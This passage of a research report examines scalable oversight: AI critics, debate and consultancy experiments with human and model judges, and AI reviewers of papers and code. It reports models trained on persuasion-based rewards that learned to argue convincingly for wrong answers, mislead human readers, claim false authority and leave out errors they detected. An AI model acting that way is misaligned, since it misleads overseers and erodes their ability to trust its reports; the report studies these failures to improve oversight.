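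The APPS reward imitated human judges well. Students typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, and Wen and colleagues designed the reward to match. Its correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two students (0.63) and higher than that between actual correctness and the students' verdicts (0.49). A model reader can therefore resemble people closely and still be a bad choice for training, because the better it imitates their shortcuts, the more effectively training steers a model toward errors that those shortcuts miss.

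Rewarding true correctness instead made the models more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. On QuALITY, the explanations were unconvincing, so many people said they were unsure. This fits Kirchner and colleagues' finding that training for correctness makes solutions hard to follow. An overseer who can't follow an argument learns little from it, but is less likely to become confident in a false answer.

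### The dispute over the setup

In December 2025, other researchers re-examined the code behind these results and attributed much of the effect on QuALITY to the training setup. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for being plausible but not for being true. The model being trained saw only the first 482 tokens of passages that average about 5,000. GPT-4o estimated that this was too little to determine the answer to about 88% of the training questions. On those questions, the model couldn't find the right answer and wasn't penalized for a wrong one, so it could improve its reward only by sounding convincing. After training, it chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

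The researchers then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the whole passage. They also switched to a newer base model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70% during training, compared with near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer model and the new instructions but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The effect therefore seems to depend on details of the model or the instructions as well as on the missing text.

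The original team replied that they had deliberately hidden the passage from the reward model, because real judges do not have time to check long documents and earlier debate experiments had also kept the story from the judge. They said that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts. They also said that they had never asked the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so, and that the flaws in their reward models differed from the weaknesses of the people who were later misled.

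This defense is more convincing for the judge than for the solver. Overseers often cannot check everything, so a judge without the passage is a fair, if extreme, model of the problem. In the earlier debate experiments, the judge could at least see which quotations were genuine. But a solver that cannot see the evidence can only try to persuade, and few developers would deliberately train one that way.

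The re-examination did not repeat the tests on people, so it does not dispute that the trained arguments misled readers who could read the passage. It also leaves the programming result mostly intact. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The increase of 18.3 points on APPS is therefore better evidence than the increase of 24.1 points on QuALITY, although the APPS result is based on ten students.

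For critics, the dispute adds a condition to the formal argument. The critic must be able to find the real faults, in addition to the judge being able to check claims. A critic that can't find them can only learn to persuade, and this would often be true of a critic of very difficult work.

### The same debates before people and models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, directly compared human and model readers. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about ten scientific developments that most people know little about, choosing each time between a true statement and a false one. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned such flights and held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory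 research and gave up because the idea was not viable.

In the debate experiment, 92 people chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy argued for an assigned side in three turns of at most 100 words. In the consultancy experiment, 80 people questioned a single copy, which argued for the true statement in some cases and the false one in others.

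| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

More people changed their answer after consultancy (43%) than after a debate (25%). But with consultancy, people who started out right were about as likely to change their answer as people who started out wrong, and it left people more confident. In debate, 35% of those who started out wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who started out right.

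Some of the debate group's improvement may reflect its low starting point, since people who merely guessed again would also have moved up from 41.3% toward 50%. But new guesses would have produced only about 1.4 corrections for every right answer lost, while the debates produced nearly five. The printed debate on supersonic flight suggests why. One side argued that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist. The other pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. A person who heard only the first side might never have learned about Concorde.

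Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate improves a reader's wider understanding, which matters if an overseer has to judge more than one answer. They asked 89 other people to judge one claim before a debate and a different claim on the same topic after it. These people were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% after it. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the uncertainty interval for the second figure runs from 49% to 67%, so people may have done no better than guessing.

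Models read debates on the same claims. The table shows their accuracy when they had no instructions to hold a particular belief.

| Reader | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

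Only the gains for people and for GPT-5.2, and the drop for Gemma, are clearly larger than chance would explain. The paper's title is a little too strong, since at least one model benefited. The comparison is also uneven because the larger models already answered most questions correctly and had less room to improve.

That difference in knowledge is a problem for a critic trained on model readers. If the judge already knows that Concorde flew, a critic gains nothing by mentioning it and may learn to argue about finer points. A person who lacks the basic fact would then find the critique unhelpful or unpersuasive, even though it was true and worked well in training. Developers could also misjudge a method. If they had tried these debates only on Claude Sonnet 4, they might have abandoned a format that helps people.

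Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, so that they would start out mistaken. After a debate, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 with these instructions fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while the accuracy of people who really held such beliefs rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Giving a judge model false beliefs may therefore be a poor way to imitate a mistaken overseer. The instructions also told the model to answer from its assigned perspective, so it may simply have been following them.

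Combining several people's verdicts helped more than having them talk to each other. When Carro and colleagues put people into groups of three after the fact and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time after a debate, up from 45.8% before it. Live discussion in small groups produced no further gain after the debate.

These debates show how capable models argue an assigned side without having been trained to win. Training could make the debater on the false side better at hiding its argument's weaknesses, or the debater on the true side better at exposing them. Debate misled only four people, too few to suggest which would happen. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not check them with experts in each field, and the questions depend more on knowing a fact than on following a long argument.

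### Which arguments change minds

People and models may also differ in what persuades them. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion, invite others to dispute it, and publicly mark replies that change their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each made up of two replies to the same post, one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models took the poster's role and judged separately whether each reply would change their view.

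The models' agreement with the posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because half of the replies had succeeded, the models matched the poster on 54% to 59% of replies, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Some of the shortfall must come from the difficulty of the task, since a person guessing what would persuade a particular stranger would also often be wrong.

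Chen and colleagues then looked for features that made a reply more likely to succeed. In the table, a figure above 1 means a feature was associated with more changed minds, and a figure below 1 means fewer.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words that the original post did not use | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
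| Words such as "we" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90 |

The third row shows the most important difference for a critic. People were more open to replies that brought in something new, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. An overseer often needs a critic to raise a point that the answer left out. A critic trained on these models' preferences might instead learn to rework the answer's own words, and people would find it less persuasive than the models did.

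Other differences between models and people could protect people. Definite language had no clear effect on the models, but people were slightly more likely to give in to it. A critic trained on human reactions might therefore learn to sound certain in order to win, while a critic trained on models' reactions would not.

The models gave more weight than people did to replies that appealed to personal experience, expertise or authoritative sources. A critic trained on the models' judgments could learn to make such appeals, much as the debaters in Reedi and colleagues' experiment came to present themselves as leading authorities. This would be a new way of misleading people, even if it worked less well on them than on models. The models also seemed less responsive than people to emotional appeals, but this difference is uncertain because only about 60 replies relied on emotion alone.

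Length swayed both kinds of reader, which is another reason for word limits like those in the DeepMind experiments.

How developers describe the judge's role also affects its verdicts. When the models predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster, all eight predicted a change of mind less often. While playing the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly reported a change of mind on 37.6% of all replies and missed a real one on 8.0%. When it was an observer, those rates were 8.6% and 38.2%, so its total error against people's real reactions hardly changed. A critic trained with the role-playing judge would be rewarded for almost any argument, while one trained with the observer would seldom be rewarded.

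The models agreed with each other considerably more than with the posters. Cheng and You found that a model's gains in persuasion carried over to other models. This may partly reflect preferences that models share and people do not, rather than a general skill, so testing a critic on a second model is a weak substitute for testing it on people.

However, Chen and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds, not whether their new opinions were better. About 72% of the posts defended a value judgment or a policy, where there may be no correct answer for a critique to reveal. Kirchner and colleagues found a much closer match between people and models on grade-school math, where both can work through the steps. A critic trained on models might therefore inform people well about faults that can be checked, such as an input that crashes a program, but its criticism of an essay or a research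 plan might appeal mostly to other models.

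## AI reviewers in use: what reviews of papers and code show

Scientists and programmers now read AI critiques in their ordinary work. They know their subjects better than most participants in the experiments above, and they have something at stake. But a new paper or program has no answer key, so it is harder to tell whether readers are better informed after reading a critique.

### An AI review for every paper

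The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 per paper. Each was clearly labeled, gave no score or recommendation, and replaced no human reviewer.

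GPT-5 wrote the reviews in stages. It separately examined each paper's story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked it for unsupported claims, and revised it. The organizers have not published the exact prompts, partly to stop authors from tailoring papers to them.

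Biswas and colleagues had a model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system reported 63.9% of them, and a single prompt reported 42.9%. The full system caught 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the significance errors. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53% of the latter, so the final review left out some errors that the system had found. Saunders and colleagues' critics similarly seemed to leave out some of what they could detect. Biswas and colleagues counted only planted errors, so their test did not measure the rate of false alarms.

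Authors and committee members could also rate AI and human reviews on a five-point scale. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead (0.67 points) on identifying technical errors. But respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors. CriticGPT had the same mix of strengths and weaknesses. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Others complained of nitpicking, excessive length and misreadings.

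Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

These ratings may not represent everyone who received a review. Authors sent in 575 responses about AI reviews, about one for every 40 papers, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond. The ratings also don't distinguish informative reviews from merely persuasive ones, because a reader who believed a false criticism would credit the review with finding an error. Authors are well placed to notice when a review misreads their paper, and they favored the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. But they may have been kinder to the AI reviews because those reviews gave no score.

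### Rating one criticism at a time

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, came closer to measuring accuracy. (This is a different Kim from the one who trained critics for writing tasks.) They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human criticisms came from the journals' published reviews, and the AI criticisms from three models that could also open each paper's supplementary files and code.

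The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. They then rated the significance of each correct criticism from 0 to 2. If a criticism was at least marginally significant, they also decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

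| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong or unclear, compared with one in thirteen of the best human reviewer's. But its correct criticisms tended to matter more, which put it ahead overall.

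The comparison probably favors the AI reviewers. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine. A reviewer limited to five criticisms will usually leave out the trivial ones, though Kim and colleagues consider the limit a handicap for the AI. The AI reviewers also had instructions to support every claim with quotations, which would raise their scores for evidence.

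The correctness ratings were expert opinions, and even specialists often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. On 27 papers, two scientists rated the same criticisms and agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time. They would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, because they called most criticisms correct.

The scientists' most frequent complaint was that AI reviewers did not know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for others to reproduce its analysis. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that the details were missing, but explained that the research group at CERN keeps them internally and that nobody expects authors to publish them. The criticism was true but would mislead an editor who didn't know the custom.

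AI reviewers also reported that papers were missing material that was in them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation. A false alarm like this is slow to check, because an overseer may have to read the whole paper to rule it out.

The AI reviewers did well on laborious checks. GPT-5.2 compared the equations in a physics paper with the paper's published code and found that the paper did not make clear which version of a formula it used. The scientist who rated this finding was impressed, and admitted to rarely reading a paper's code because it takes too long.

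About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of these were correct. But when Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Part of this difference is because human reviews are longer, which leaves more pairs that don't match. Still, an overseer should treat agreement between AI reviewers as weaker confirmation than agreement between people.

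Kim and colleagues also built a benchmark in which an AI agent rates the criticisms instead of scientists. The best agents agreed with individual scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. Yet on the benchmark, the agent found that 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards, compared with 60.0% when scientists rated them. The two samples were not identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the agent was more lenient. A critic trained to win the agent's approval could learn to make criticisms that scientists would reject.

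Giving readers the same critique may also make their judgments more alike. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, gave one ChatGPT critique of a conference paper to four people, who rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Two of the four never opened the paper. The critique may have anchored their ratings, but four ratings of one paper are weak evidence.

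### When a comment is worth a programmer's time

To keep false alarms rare, Trębacz and colleagues chose to let OpenAI's reviewer miss some bugs. They want the expected benefit of a comment to exceed its expected cost. If p is the probability that a comment is correct, its value is:

value = p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose catching an ordinary bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm does harm equal to another 20 lost minutes by distracting the programmer and reducing trust. The comment is worth posting if it is more than 37.5% likely to be correct. If catching a serious bug saves ten hours, the threshold falls to about 5%. A style comment that saves five minutes isn't worth posting even if it is certainly correct, because checking it takes 10.

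These thresholds depend on the reader's time, whereas an effect reward sets them by how the solver reacts to criticism. With the numbers above, the reviewer should say nothing about an ordinary bug that it considers 30% likely, so a lack of comments does not mean that it approves of the code. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could start treating a review without comments as a guarantee of safe code.

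Better tools can reduce both kinds of error. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. Users can also adjust the balance between them by telling the reviewer to report only the most certain problems or as many as possible.

### Counting the comments that programmers act on

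Developers of these tools commonly measure success by whether programmers act on the comments. At OpenAI, programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) uses "precision" to mean the share of its reviewer's suggestions that appear in the final code.

This is an effect measure because it records what the human reader did, not whether the comment was true. It works like an effect reward when a developer uses it to train or select an AI reviewer, as at least two companies have done.

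Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams, trained a filter to decide which of its AI reviewer's comments to post. The training data consisted of more than 53,000 comments, each labeled by whether the programmer later changed the line it referred to. Atlassian calls these labels the ground truth. The filter is given only the comment, not the code, so it cannot check whether the comment is true and can only learn what kinds of comments programmers tend to act on. With the filter, programmers acted on 40% to 45% of comments, close to the company's figure for human reviewers.

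Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, selected whole versions of its AI reviewer, Bugbot, in a similar way. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, explains that the company tested each change and released it if programmers resolved a larger share of the bugs Bugbot reported. That share rose from 52% in July 2025 to 78%. Bugbot now also learns rules from programmers' reactions and replies, and from problems it missed that human reviewers raised.

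The programmer who wrote the code is in some ways a better reader to optimize for than a judge model, because they know what the code should do, can run it, and have little reason to make pointless changes. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, found evidence that programmers reject bad comments. They studied 54,713 AI comments on open-source projects and read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. The most common reasons for leaving a comment unresolved were that the suggestion was wrong or that the programmer had chosen the design deliberately.

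Zhao counts every unresolved comment as a false positive, but some may be correct. The programmer may have written the code that way deliberately, put off the change, or never read the comment. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments that Cynthia and colleagues collected had any reply, so it is unknown why most were left unresolved.

Whether people act on a comment also depends on their experience with the project. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), newcomers to a project acted on 16% of valid AI comments and the most experienced contributors on 3.3%. Newcomers may make more mistakes that need fixing, or they may be more willing to do what a comment says. A reviewer selected by how often people act on its comments would score higher in either case.

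Cynthia and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether programmers resolved a comment was whether it included replacement code, and that programmers acted less often on long comments. Replacement code is easy to check, but also easy to paste in without understanding the problem. Selecting comments that programmers act on could therefore favor ones like the bare instruction in the `average` example.

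### Changed code and repaired faults

A change to the code doesn't always repair the fault. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject quantities of zero or less but accepts −3. If the programmer only reformats the line, a measure like Atlassian's counts the review comment as a success. A later revision might reject −3 but still accept zero. Another might fix the function completely, but a change elsewhere could then bring the fault back.

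Alenezi built artificial histories of small programs in which the true state of each fault was known. When a fault was still present, a measure based on changed lines wrongly counted it as resolved 72.9% of the time. This figure depends on how the histories were built, so it does not show how often the mistake happens in real projects. Cursor's measure is stricter because a model checks whether the author had addressed the comment by the time the change was merged. But it would still count a comment about an invented bug as addressed if the comment led the author to find and fix a real one.

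A model, rather than a person, may act on the comment. Trębacz and colleagues say that programmers often use Codex, OpenAI's coding model, to make the changes. A programmer who passes the comment straight to Codex has learned nothing from it, but the comment still counts as a success under the measure.

The measure also leaves out bugs that the reviewer never mentions, so a reviewer could raise its score by commenting only on obvious faults. Cursor reports that Bugbot's resolution rate improved while the number of bugs it flagged per run rose from 0.4 to 0.7, so the improvement did not come from flagging fewer bugs. But nobody knows how many bugs it missed. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the developers' most frequent complaint was incomplete AI comments, which 54% encountered at least half the time.

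People also find it hard to judge the comments directly. In a talk about OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz says that even experienced engineers hired to do this struggled to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. She had also dismissed comments on her own code, then found after an hour's work that they were right. More than 80% of reactions to OpenAI's reviewer were positive, but quick reactions are weak evidence when correctness is this hard to judge. They also come only from people who choose to react. In one experiment at Atlassian, engineers rated a comment in only 4% to 8.8% of runs.

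A better test is whether changes need bug fixes after they are merged. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer now do, which suggests that the reviewer catches real faults. However, they give no figures, and other improvements at the company could have contributed to the drop.

Even a well-measured fault in one of these reviewers would be hard to trace to an effect reward. Trębacz says that programmers' responses offer an extra training signal, but OpenAI has not described the reward it used. Atlassian disclosed how it trained its filter, but the comments came from GPT-4o and later Claude models, which other companies trained.
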